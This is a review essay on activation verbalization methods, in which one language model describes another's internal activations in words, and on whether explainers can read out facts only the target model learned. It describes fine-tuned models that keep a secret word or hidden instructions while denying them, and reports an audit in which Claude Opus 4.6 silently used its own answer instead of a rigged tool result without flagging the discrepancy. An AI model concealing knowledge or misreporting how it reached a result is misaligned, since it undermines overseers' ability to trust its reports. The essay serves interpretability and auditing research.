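# Can an explainer model describe knowledge that it does not itself possess?

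## What it means to report knowledge one does not have

Activation verbalization is a family of methods in AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. One language model receives part of another model's internal state and describes it in prose, so a researcher can ask in English what the state contains. Two influential versions appeared in early 2024. By November 2026, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues' *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), covered the methods alongside much older tools.

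The methods would be most useful where the two models know different things, such as when a newly trained model has picked up a fact, a habit or a secret that the explainer never learned. Researchers disagree on whether the explainer can describe what the other model learned. It may extract the missing knowledge from the state it receives, or it may give the answer it would have guessed without that state, and the description is similarly fluent either way.

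A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token, called an activation. The next layer adds to this vector, and the last layer converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The target model is the model whose activations a researcher wants explained, and the explainer is the model that receives those activations and describes them in words. Target-only knowledge is knowledge the target model has that the input text does not contain and that nobody taught to the explainer.

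Older tools avoid the problem by doing less. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from activations, such as whether a film review is positive. It needs labelled examples, and its answers come from a fixed list. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an activation from a middle layer and shows which single tokens rank highest. An explainer can answer any question in whole sentences, but it is a full language model with its own store of facts and expectations.

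### How an activation gets into another model

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out the procedure in four steps. (Their paper uses "target model" for the explainer and "source model" for the model under inspection.)

1. Run the target model on some text and copy the activation at one layer and one position, for instance at the word "CEO".
2. If the two models differ, pass the vector through a map that converts it to the explainer's format. If they are the same model, leave it alone.
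3. Run the explainer on a separate prompt that contains a placeholder, as far as a chosen layer.
4. Overwrite the explainer's own vector at the placeholder with the copied one, and let the remaining layers run.

One of their prompts is a string of repetitions: "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The examples set up a pattern of repeating each item, and the vector is inserted at the question mark. The prompt has nothing to do with chief executives, so if the explainer continues with "CEO", the inserted vector is the reason.

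Other prompts require more than repetition. In the prompt "The largest city in x", the researchers replaced the vector for "x" with one that the target model had computed for "United States", then checked whether "New York City" appeared in the continuation. This method required no training, and it significantly outperformed a trained probe on six of twelve such tasks. At naming a company's CEO, it scored 47.8% and the probe scored 5.0%.

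It is less clear what the score measures. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion can add information the vector did not contain. The copied vector may encode only "this is the United States", and the explainer's later layers may supply New York. In this experiment GPT-J was both the explainer and the model being explained, so the answer would be correct whether New York came from the vector or from the later layers.

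Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same method in *SelfIE*. Their prompt has a placeholder, where they insert the activation, followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message", which refers to that activation. In most experiments, they repeated the placeholder five times, inserted the same vector into all five at the third layer, and let the model write freely.

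Neither method trains the explainer to read a vector taken from a different layer and context. Barez and colleagues warn that inserting such a vector can put the explainer in states unlike any in its training, where its output degrades. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, therefore trained the explainer to answer questions about inserted activations. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saved its activations. They paired these with a question about how the assistant will speak and the correct answer. The explainer began as a copy of the target model. Training on 16,732 such items raised the probability it gave to the correct answer when the target's layer 15 activations were inserted at its bottom layer.

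In this set-up, an explainer could learn the shortcut of transcribing the instruction, because the activations over the instruction carry its words. Pan and colleagues hid some of the activations during training to make that harder.

Later explainers mostly keep this recipe and vary the data and the insertion. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, who trained on a much wider mix of tasks, found that overwriting the explainer's vector made activations grow excessively during training, so they add to it:

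h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here v is the activation from the target model, h is the vector the explainer had already computed at the placeholder, and the bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing v by its own length leaves only its direction. Multiplying by |h| then gives it the length the explainer is used to at that point. If |h| is 10 and |v| is 250, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. The explainer can therefore handle vectors from different layers without separate tuning, at the price of losing anything the target model encoded in the length of v. The addition happens after the explainer's second layer. For three activations from layer 18 of a model that has read a film review, the whole prompt is:

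> Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

Each of the first three question marks is a placeholder that receives one vector.

### What the explainer may lack

"Knowledge the explainer does not have" covers at least three situations, and they make different demands on the activation.

The explainer may lack a fact that joins concepts it already has. Suppose researchers train a target model on the biography of an invented woman, Maria, whose favourite dish is ramen. The explainer has no information about Maria, but it has the word "ramen" and knows what ramen and a favourite dish are. The activation only has to indicate one item in a vocabulary the explainer already has.

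The explainer may instead lack a skill, and whether that matters depends on the layer from which the researcher copies the activation. Karvonen and colleagues used target models that follow instructions written in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. An explainer that cannot decode base64 could still name the result if the target model had finished decoding by the copied layer. If the researcher copied from too early a layer, the explainer would have to do the decoding itself and would fail.

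Conversely, the explainer sometimes does work that the target model failed to do. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested a model on 46 two-step questions, such as "Who is the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script?", after confirming that it could answer each step separately. It answered 19.57% correctly when asked directly. When they took the activation for the inner phrase and inserted it into the outer question, accuracy rose to 50% because the later layers completed the inference. This is useful for correcting errors, but the new answer would misdescribe what the model had worked out in the first run.

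Finally, the explainer may lack the concept itself. A target model trained on unusual data might learn a regularity that no word describes. No single token would then be the right answer, and the explainer could at best describe the regularity using concepts it already has.

Having a piece of knowledge differs from being able to state it. Correct answers are the obvious sign that a model knows something, but this sign can fail for both the target model and the explainer. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a model to work with a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without disclosing it. When the copies gave hints and had been trained only on this game, an explainer trained only on the original model's activations recovered the exact word from these target models 94% of the time, even though they kept it out of their text.

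The researchers then trained explainers on the activations of these secret-keeping copies. Explainers trained on a copy with a different secret recovered the word 71% of the time, while those trained on a copy with the same secret recovered it only 35% of the time. Yet probes could still find the word in the explainer's own layers, even though the explainer did not output it. A wrong or empty answer is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacked the fact.

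*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter notion than target-only knowledge. It defines privileged information as information that can be found by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Maria's ramen would not be privileged if the target model names the dish when asked. It is still a good test case because the explainer never learned it and the researcher knows the right answer.

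### A test based on random facts

To establish cleanly that knowledge passed from the target model to the explainer, an experimenter can first train a randomly chosen fact, K, into the target. K might be Maria's favourite dish, drawn from a list of twenty with equal odds. The experimenter then runs the target on a text that does not reveal K, such as a sentence containing only Maria's name, and copies the activation h. The explainer receives h and a fixed question and produces an answer Y.

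If the explainer's weights do not depend on K, and neither does the question, then K can influence Y only by way of h. For chains of this form information theory supplies the data-processing inequality:

I(K;Y) ≤ I(K;h)

Mutual information, I(A;B), measures in bits how much learning either variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality means that no processing of h can produce information about K that h did not contain. If h contains none, then Y is statistically independent of K, and the explainer will be right one time in twenty on average. Favoring some foods over others does not change this rate. An explainer that always answers "pizza" is also right one time in twenty, because every food was equally likely to be drawn.

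A score reliably above chance therefore means that the explainer received some information through the activation. A related result, Fano's inequality, gives a lower bound on how much. Picking one dish out of twenty takes 4.32 bits. An explainer with 35% accuracy must have received at least 0.63 bits, while at 5% accuracy, which is chance, the lower bound is zero.

One correct answer proves nothing, since a guess would be right one time in twenty, so researchers need to test many people or many facts. They also have to account for how common each answer is when they compute chance. If thirty of a hundred invented people like pizza best, an explainer that always answers "pizza" scores 30%. Allowing several guesses also raises the odds of a correct answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it appeared for any choice of insertion layer, which gave the explainer one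 guess per layer. Li and colleagues suspect that this explains some successes on favourite sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers.

The inequality also holds in only one direction, so a score at chance does not show that h lacked the information, as the secret-word explainers demonstrate. Even when the score is above chance, the target model may not use the information, a caveat that Barez and colleagues stress for every method that decodes activations.

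An explainer can do well on a badly designed test without receiving any knowledge that only the target model has. This can happen in three ways. The first is text inversion, in which the explainer recovers the text that the target model was reading and answers from that. If the text mentions ramen, the explainer can recover the word from the activation, but anyone could have read it in the text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input from activations, then gave the rebuilt text to a model that saw no activations. That model scored 0.79 on naming a country's currency, the same score as an explainer trained with the LatentQA method.

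Training can encourage this shortcut. In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) attribute part of the difficulty of evaluating Activation Oracles to about 600,000 training examples, a large share of the total, in which the task is to predict tokens near the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a remedy in which one model turns the activation into text without seeing any question, and a separate model answers from that text alone. A reader can then see what the answer is based on, but training an explainer to rebuild the input does little to encourage it to add what only the target model knew.

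The better defence is to hold the text fixed and change the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three fine-tuned copies of one model, each trained to conceal a different word. Its explainer came from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which the first describes an activation in words and the second rebuilds the activation from those words. The explainer was the same for all three copies, yet it gave three different answers. It could not have produced them by recovering the text, because the text was the same each time.

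A prior answer is one that the explainer would have given without the activation. Every capable model knows that the currency of the United States is the dollar, so a correct reply doesn't show whether the knowledge came from the explainer or the target model. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work by Jakkli and colleagues, lists both prior answers and text inversion as confounds. Drawing the fact at random removes the advantage of the explainer's prior knowledge.

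Leakage in training breaks the condition that the explainer's weights be independent of K. This happens most plainly when the explainer trains on the same biographies as the target model. It happens more subtly when a researcher tries several explainers, or several wordings of the question, and keeps whichever scores best on the facts under test. In a control run by Li and colleagues, an explainer trained on invented biographies still supplied their details when given activations from a target model that had never been trained on them.

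### Why stereotyped facts look readable

Randomly chosen facts also show how an explainer's expectations can outweigh evidence it has received. In an invented example, Maria's favourite dish is ramen. When asked for her favourite dish with no activation inserted, the explainer gives "pizza" a probability of 0.50 and "ramen" 0.02, with the remaining 0.48 spread over other dishes.

Inserting the activation multiplies the odds of ramen over pizza by some factor r. Ramen overtakes pizza only when 0.02 × r exceeds 0.50, so r must be greater than 25. A language model gets relative probabilities by taking the exponential of each token's score, so a factor of 25 is a shift of about 3.2 in the difference between the two scores. If the shift is smaller, an explainer that outputs its most likely answer still outputs "pizza".

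The table applies the same strength of evidence to two versions of Maria, one who likes pizza best and one who likes ramen best. The factor multiplies the weight of the dish she actually likes best and leaves the other weights unchanged.

| Factor in favour of the true dish | Pizza true: probability of pizza | Ramen true: probability of ramen | Ramen true: probability of pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
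| 1 (no evidence) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

The explainer gets the pizza-lover right with no evidence. It still gets the ramen-lover wrong when the evidence favors ramen by a factor of 10, although that evidence raises the probability of ramen more than eightfold. An explainer that reads nothing will therefore get full marks on a test built from facts that fit a stereotype, and one that reads a fair amount can score zero on a test built from facts that contradict it.

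Comparing the explainer's probabilities with and without the activation avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues used this comparison for a related problem, which was to find out which of an explainer's words came from the activation. An explainer that reads "Mount Everest", for example, may continue with "is a popular tourist attraction". Their relevancy score is each word's probability with the activation minus its probability without it. For the ramen-lover at a factor of 10, ramen scores +0.15 and pizza −0.08, so the score clearly shows evidence that is absent from the answer.

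*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that its explainers tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activation held. When asked whether the target model's reasoning was sycophantic (bent towards what the user wanted to hear), an earlier explainer had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. But its preference for "Yes" over "No" was stronger in the cases where "Yes" was right. Its AUC, the chance that a random true case gets a higher "Yes" score than a random false one, was 0.83. The explainer had most of the information it needed, but its threshold for answering "Yes" was too high.

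Bauer and colleagues also tried to strengthen the evidence by inserting the activation at a greater length than the formula above gives. Overall performance rose only slightly, but the score for avoiding invented details rose from 79% to 85%. They guess that language models tend to give each token about as much weight as its neighbours, and that a longer vector helps overcome this tendency.

The same arithmetic applies to the best-known planted facts in this literature, the PersonaQA biographies of Li and colleagues. An explainer's accuracy on a person's country of origin was 0.72 when the countries matched the names and 0.03 after the researchers shuffled them. Accuracy would drop this way if the activation contained no trace of the country, or if the trace was too faint to outweigh what the name suggests.

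## The view that explainers speak from their own knowledge

Li and colleagues interpret that drop as a sign that the explainer had been reporting its own knowledge. They argue that an explainer recovers much of the input text from the activations and then answers from its own knowledge. They show that a standard benchmark cannot be used to distinguish the explainer's knowledge from that of the model it explains, and then build a test in which the two models have different knowledge.

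### Answering from the text alone

The benchmark consists of facts such as the currency of a country or the sport an athlete plays. The papers that introduced Patchscopes and LatentQA had both used it. The target model reads a snippet that mentions the subject but leaves out the answer, for example "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". The explainer receives the activations and must name the currency. A reply counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in its first twenty tokens.

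As a control, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the snippet and the question as plain text, with no activations. If the target's internal state held useful information beyond the text, an explainer with access to that state should beat the control. They ran the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, each with about eight billion parameters, and in both cases the target and the explainer came from the same model. The table shows the Llama scores, and its last column comes from a follow-up experiment in which Llama read a reconstruction of the snippet.

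| Question | LatentQA-trained explainer | Patchscopes | Text only | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a dish comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
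| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The LatentQA-trained explainer ties with the control on average. Patchscopes scores much lower, even with 32 attempts at each question, one per layer. On Ministral, the control scores 0.68, the LatentQA-trained explainer 0.61, and Patchscopes 0.27.

On Llama, the explainer beat the control on both athlete questions by seven or eight points, though this does not show in the averages. Both differences were statistically significant, but they may only reflect reply length. A chat model given plain text tends to write a long reply and can hit the twenty-token limit before it answers, whereas LatentQA training teaches short replies. On Ministral, the control did better on the sport question. The Patchscopes figures also deserve some caution, since the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when Li and colleagues reran the evaluation sequentially instead of in parallel.

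A tie does not show that the explainer failed to use the target's knowledge. The explainer was not given the snippet, so it must have got at least "New Zealand" from the activations. If it had also got "dollar" from them, it would have scored about the same.

The sceptical account works only if the activations hold enough of the text for an explainer to recover it. Li and colleagues trained models to reconstruct text from activations, using 8.8 million passages from a web-search collection. The reconstructions were nearly word for word when the models had the layer 15 activations of every token. When they had only one activation, the reconstructions kept the sentence structure but not the names, so that "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

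They then had Llama answer the benchmark questions from the full reconstructions, and it averaged 0.64 again. A second version of Llama, which they had trained on LatentQA's questions in text form, averaged 0.54. With reconstructions from a single activation, the average was about 0.30. That is below Patchscopes' score with 32 attempts, but roughly three times its score with one attempt from the same layer.

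A mathematical result suggests that such reconstructions are possible. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost surely give a language model different activations at the last token. The activation is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so the weights that give two texts the same activation are either all possible weights or a set of zero volume. The first case is ruled out because one can construct weights that give the two texts different activations. In the second case, randomly chosen initial weights have probability zero of being in the set, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move them into it.

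Nikolaou and colleagues also give a procedure for recovering the text exactly. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the procedure can recover the text one token at a time. At each position, it runs the target model with each candidate token until the computed activation matches the observed one. This requires the target model and the activations at every position. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

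An explainer may not perform any such search, but the theorem implies that any question answerable from the text plus general knowledge is also answerable, in principle, from the activations plus general knowledge. A good score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of anything more.

Newer results strengthen the case that rebuilding the text is enough to answer questions about it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses one model to rebuild the text from a single Llama activation and another to answer questions from the rebuilt text. The pair scored 0.61. On the same texts, a LatentQA-trained explainer scored 0.48, an Activation Oracle 0.42 and Patchscopes 0.03.

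The rebuilding model's lead came from preference training. After learning only to reproduce the text, it scored 0.46, slightly below the LatentQA-trained explainer. The researchers then sampled eight reconstructions per text, ranked them by how well they supported answers and preserved names and numbers, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. The same language model provided the training rewards and graded the final answers, so some of the gain may be specific to that grader.

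### People who exist only in the target's training data

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA to separate the two models' knowledge. It covers 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all. The researchers then trained the target model to predict these texts token by token. At test time, the target receives only "My name is" followed by a person's name. The explainer then completes a phrase such as "The favorite food of x", with the target's activations in place of x.

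The collection comes in three versions:

- In the ordinary version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the Shuffled version, the names and attributes are the same but the pairings are not. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes Argentine barbecue and skiing.
- In the Fantasy version, everything is invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

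A model that has read none of the biographies can still do fairly well on the ordinary version. Given only the name as text, Llama got the country right 36% of the time, despite losing points for long replies. The first two columns below show the LatentQA-trained explainer's scores on the ordinary and Shuffled versions. For the third, Li and colleagues kept the Shuffled target's activations but scored the explainer's answers against the original biographies, which that target had never learned.

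| Attribute | Ordinary target, ordinary answers | Shuffled target, shuffled answers | Shuffled target, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The target had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the explainer still placed people in the countries their names suggested 94% of the time. We would expect this if the explainer recovered the name from the activations and guessed the country from it.

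The explainer gave the stereotyped country less often for the target trained on stereotypes than for the other target, 72% of the time against 94%. If the activations had moved its answers even slightly towards what the target had learned, it should have given that country more often. The target's knowledge of where these people came from therefore did not cause the difference. Accuracy on countries collapsed in the same way for Ministral, falling from 1.00 on the ordinary version to 0.01 on the Shuffled one.

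Patchscopes seemed to do better on the Shuffled version, scoring 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. To see how much of this was luck, Li and colleagues gave a text-only model as many attempts at each question as Patchscopes gets, and accepted any correct reply. It scored 0.19 on both. This model was given no activations, so repeated guessing could explain most of Patchscopes' apparent success.

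On the Fantasy version, every explainer scored zero on every attribute, except for one Patchscopes hit on Ministral that was only a match inside a longer word. The target had learned the material reasonably well. It scored between 0.50 (board games) and 0.92 (music genres) at completing sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", while an untrained Llama scored zero.

These zeros are the most striking results in the paper, but they are hard to interpret. To answer "Zephyrball", an explainer has to learn from the activation which sport the person likes and also produce a word it has never seen. An explainer that could read "this person's favourite sport is the one played with holographic balls" but couldn't produce the word would still score zero. The Shuffled version avoids this problem because all its answers are real words, but there the name biases the explainer towards a stereotype, so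 neither version tests a missing fact in isolation.

The wording of a question can also outweigh the activations. When Li and colleagues asked about the New Zealand coin snippet and said that the official currency "must be" the shekel, the LatentQA-trained explainer agreed. When they suggested the forint but said they were not sure, it corrected them to the New Zealand dollar.

### Changing what the explainer knows

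If answers come from the explainer, teaching it new facts should change them, whatever the target has learned. In one test, Li and colleagues used the Shuffled biographies. They inserted the activation for a person's name into a prompt that paired other names with descriptions, and checked whether the explainer continued with the right attribute.

An ordinary Llama explainer was right 2 or 3% of the time, whether the target had learned the Shuffled biographies or never seen them. When both models had learned them, accuracy rose to between 31 and 35% for activations from the first seven layers. It is unclear how much of that rise came from the explainer's knowledge alone, because the paper does not report results for an explainer that had learned the biographies and a target that had not.

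They do report that case for the Fantasy world, which they enlarged to 200 people while cutting the possible answers to at most ten per attribute. The target learned about all 200. The explainer learned about 160 of them before its LatentQA training, and the test used the remaining 40. The companion experiment used the same explainer, but the target was an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on text about any of these people. A faithful explainer should score zero there, since the target contains no information about them.

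| Attribute | Patchscopes, both models trained | Patchscopes, only explainer trained | LatentQA-trained, both models trained | LatentQA-trained, only explainer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
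| Average | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Removing the target's knowledge did not lower the average for either method. This suggests that the target's activations added little and that the explainers answered from what they had learned in their own training.

Li and colleagues go further and conclude that explainers may have to train on the same data as the target. The scores support this conclusion less well, because guessing would produce scores above zero. The 40 test people were missing from the explainer's biographies, so it shared mainly a vocabulary of invented words with the target. Once an explainer knows the ten possible dishes, a single guess is right about one time in ten, or more often if some dishes are more common, and Patchscopes has 32 attempts.

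The two experiments are also harder to compare than they look. Li and colleagues say the explainer knew the names in the companion experiment, whereas it had never seen those in the main experiment. If so, two things changed at once. The 0.24 could include some knowledge from the target, and the 0.27 could include some that the explainer remembered. The explainer can't have remembered much, though, because before its LatentQA training it could recall 93% of the foods and 97% of the sports in its biographies, far more than it produced here.

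The missing control would pair the untrained target with the same 40 unfamiliar people. Their names carry no stereotypes and the explainer knows all the possible answers, so this control would come close to isolating the effect of a missing fact. A low score would mean that some of the 0.24 had come from the target. However, the target's activations may have contained little information to find, since a probe trained on them averaged only 0.25.

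In one of the paper's less prominent experiments, the explainer does seem to report some knowledge that only the target has. The target read a description of a person's attributes that ended with "Their name is", so it was about to output the name. The explainer had learned the ordinary biographies and the target had learned the Shuffled ones, so only the target could match the description to the right person. Given activations from the last two layers, the explainer gave part of the right name 14% of the time. When the target had also learned the ordinary biographies, the figure was zero.

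Li and colleagues attribute this to the two models' shared origin. Inserting a late activation into the same layer of a sibling model is much like letting the target finish its own sentence. This explanation seems right, and it explains why the explainer never produced a full name. Still, the name fragment came from the target, so an explainer can pass on a fact it was never taught, at least when the target is about to state it.

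### Small models and narrow training

All of these experiments used models with about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Li and colleagues kept to that size, which earlier work had also used, because of the cost of training. They leave open whether larger explainers would be more faithful.

Size alone does not seem to solve the problem. In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues tested a target and an explainer of 32 billion parameters, and the explainer had trained on a much broader mix of tasks than LatentQA. They gave the target maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary detail. From its reasoning they picked out phrases such as "That means we only need to", which appeared with both kinds of problem and gave no hint of which kind it was solving. The target's internal state should still have differed between the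 two. The explainer classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases.

They also asked the explainer about subjects that Chinese models have learned about but avoid discussing, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The explainer sometimes revealed more without the target's activations than with them. It was a version of the target model, so it had already learned the facts, and its new training seems to have made it less likely to withhold them. A researcher who had not tested the explainer without activations could easily have thought it was reading these answers from the target.

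The same explainer did respond to some differences in the activations. When the researchers gently pushed the target towards talking like a pirate, the explainer detected the change while the target's text still looked normal. The secret-word experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* also showed that one explainer can give three different answers for the same text when the target changes. So it is too strong to say that explainers only recover text and add what they already know.

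A more serious objection to the sceptical case is that LatentQA is narrow. Its questions mostly concern how an assistant will behave under a given instruction, which is very different from asking where a stranger was born. The target in that training is also a copy of the model from which the explainer started, so both have the same knowledge and the explainer is never wrong to rely on its own. Nothing in the training teaches it to prefer the activations when they conflict with its own knowledge, as they do with the Shuffled biographies.

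Bauer and colleagues make a related criticism of LatentQA. They think the answers to its questions are often hard to retrieve from activations, so training on them encourages little beyond text inversion and may directly reward guessing. If they are right, the explainer had been trained to produce the behavior Li and colleagues observed.

Broader training does help. Karvonen and colleagues compared explainers trained only on LatentQA's questions with explainers that also learned to classify texts and predict nearby words. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and on their own version of PersonaQA the trained explainers beat an untrained one. They also found that a target's recall of planted facts can depend on how the question is asked. Their targets answered open questions about the invented people with over 80% accuracy, but scored near chance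 on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A target that recalls a favourite dish under one phrasing but not another may not represent the dish at all when it reads "My name is".

Li and colleagues interpret the zeros cautiously. They write that explainers "may" fail when their knowledge differs from the target's, and that the methods remain promising. They also acknowledge that Ministral may have mostly failed to explain Llama's activations because their training was inadequate. They call for better tests, such as finding inputs on which the target and the explainer give different answers, then checking whether the explainer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations.

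## The view that explainers can read out facts they were never taught

Karvonen and colleagues expected explainers to do better with broader training than LatentQA provides, and built explainers called Activation Oracles. They tested the oracles on models that had learned secrets or facts in later training that the oracles had not received.

The training set has about a million examples. About 64,000 are questions from LatentQA. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about activations, adapted from seven existing classification tasks, such as judging whether a statement is true or a review is positive. In the remaining 600,000, the explainer has to write the words that came just before or just after the activations it received. This last task needs no labels, so any text can be used. Training an explainer for an eight-billion-parameter model takes about ten hours on one data-centre chip.

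All of those activations come from the original model. A researcher can fine-tune a copy of that model to keep a secret, run it on a text that doesn't mention the secret, and give the resulting activations to the explainer without changing the explainer's weights. Neither those weights nor the question depends on the secret, so the experiment meets the conditions of the random-fact test. The test is also hard, because the explainer's training never required it to report knowledge of the target model's that was missing from the text.

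### Secret words and planted biographies

The main secrets came from a version of the game Taboo. Each of twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a different word, such as "gold" or "cloud", without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues gave the copies prompts such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and passed the activations to the explainer, which had to name the secret word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model, which was based on the logit lens.

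The prompts were the same for every copy, so an explainer that ignored the activations, or recovered only the prompt from them, could be right at most 5% of the time on average, as in the random-fact test with twenty dishes. Karvonen and colleagues tried two wordings of the question and kept the better one, but that does not raise the limit. The explainer was right 21% of the time, so it must have been getting information about the word from the target.

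Other copies of Gemma had learned to treat the user as male or as female while denying that they knew the user's gender. The explainer also beat the earlier white-box methods (those that look inside the model) on this test, but a correct answer is weaker evidence when only two are possible. The result could also depend on small training choices. An explainer trained only on LatentQA's questions scored 91% with the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and 65% with the second best. Scores varied much less when the explainer was trained on the full mixture.

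Another test used the base64 instructions described earlier, which Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow without revealing. The explainer recovered 59% of them, compared with 52% for the best white-box method. Because the instruction is in the prompt, the test measures whether the explainer can access the target's decoding of it, rather than a fact only the target knows. According to a summary of the work by Anthropic, this was the only secret-keeping test where prompting the target worked better than the explainer.

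Planted biographies make a harder test, because a single target has to hold hundreds of separate facts. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of PersonaQA, with 100 invented people and 500 biographies and interviews for each. They used the Shuffled version rather than the Fantasy one, so the right answer was always a word the explainer already knew.

On the open models, an untrained explainer answered correctly about 5% of the time and a fully trained one about 14%. Often only three to five of the hundred people shared a given food or sport, so always giving one answer would score roughly 3 to 5%. Guessing from the name would do no better, because the shuffle broke the link between names and tastes. If the trained explainer guesses at that rate whenever it cannot read the answer, then it read about one answer in ten to reach 14%. The transfer of facts is real but small, given that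 the targets themselves answered over 80% of open questions correctly.

The explainer for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, scored 35%, which on the same assumption is about one answer in three. The reason is unclear, because every training mixture gave about the same score on this model and the explainer differed from the others in several ways. For instance, Karvonen and colleagues retrained all of its weights instead of a small add-on, and gave it activations from only one middle layer. Haiku may also have stored the biographies in a form that was easier to read.

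### Explainers trained by reconstruction

About 400,000 of the training examples for Activation Oracles are questions with prepared answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did away with the questions. Their explainer receives one activation, h, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If its attempt is ĥ, the pair's error is the average squared distance between the two:

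L = average of |h − ĥ|²

To make this easier to interpret, they compare it with the error of always answering with the mean activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A pair that learned nothing beyond the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the pair reduces it to 0.15, the score is 0.7.

The two models train together. In the open-model versions, the explainer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description. Reinforcement learning then makes the explainer more likely to write descriptions like those that led to small reconstruction errors. The reconstructor learns to predict the true activations from the descriptions through ordinary supervised learning.

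Both start as copies of the target, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activations come from. A fresh copy writes nonsense when it receives a middle-layer vector as if it were a word, so they first train it on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the descriptions readable.

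This reward discourages some kinds of guessing. Suppose an activation encodes ramen and the explainer writes "pizza" because pizza is more popular. The reconstructor has no other information, so it builds a vector for pizza, and the explainer loses reward. But the explainer gains little by stating what the reconstructor can infer. If the description mentions the United States, the reconstructor can infer that the currency is the dollar.

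Copying the input text also helps with reconstruction, and the descriptions sometimes quote it. They cannot reproduce all of it because they are under 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. But the target in training is the model that both halves started from, so the explainer is never trained to report facts that only the target has learned. Any ability to report such facts has to carry over from reading other things.

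Anthropic used these explainers to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the explainer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

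In another case, they rigged a code-execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then used its own figure, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this.

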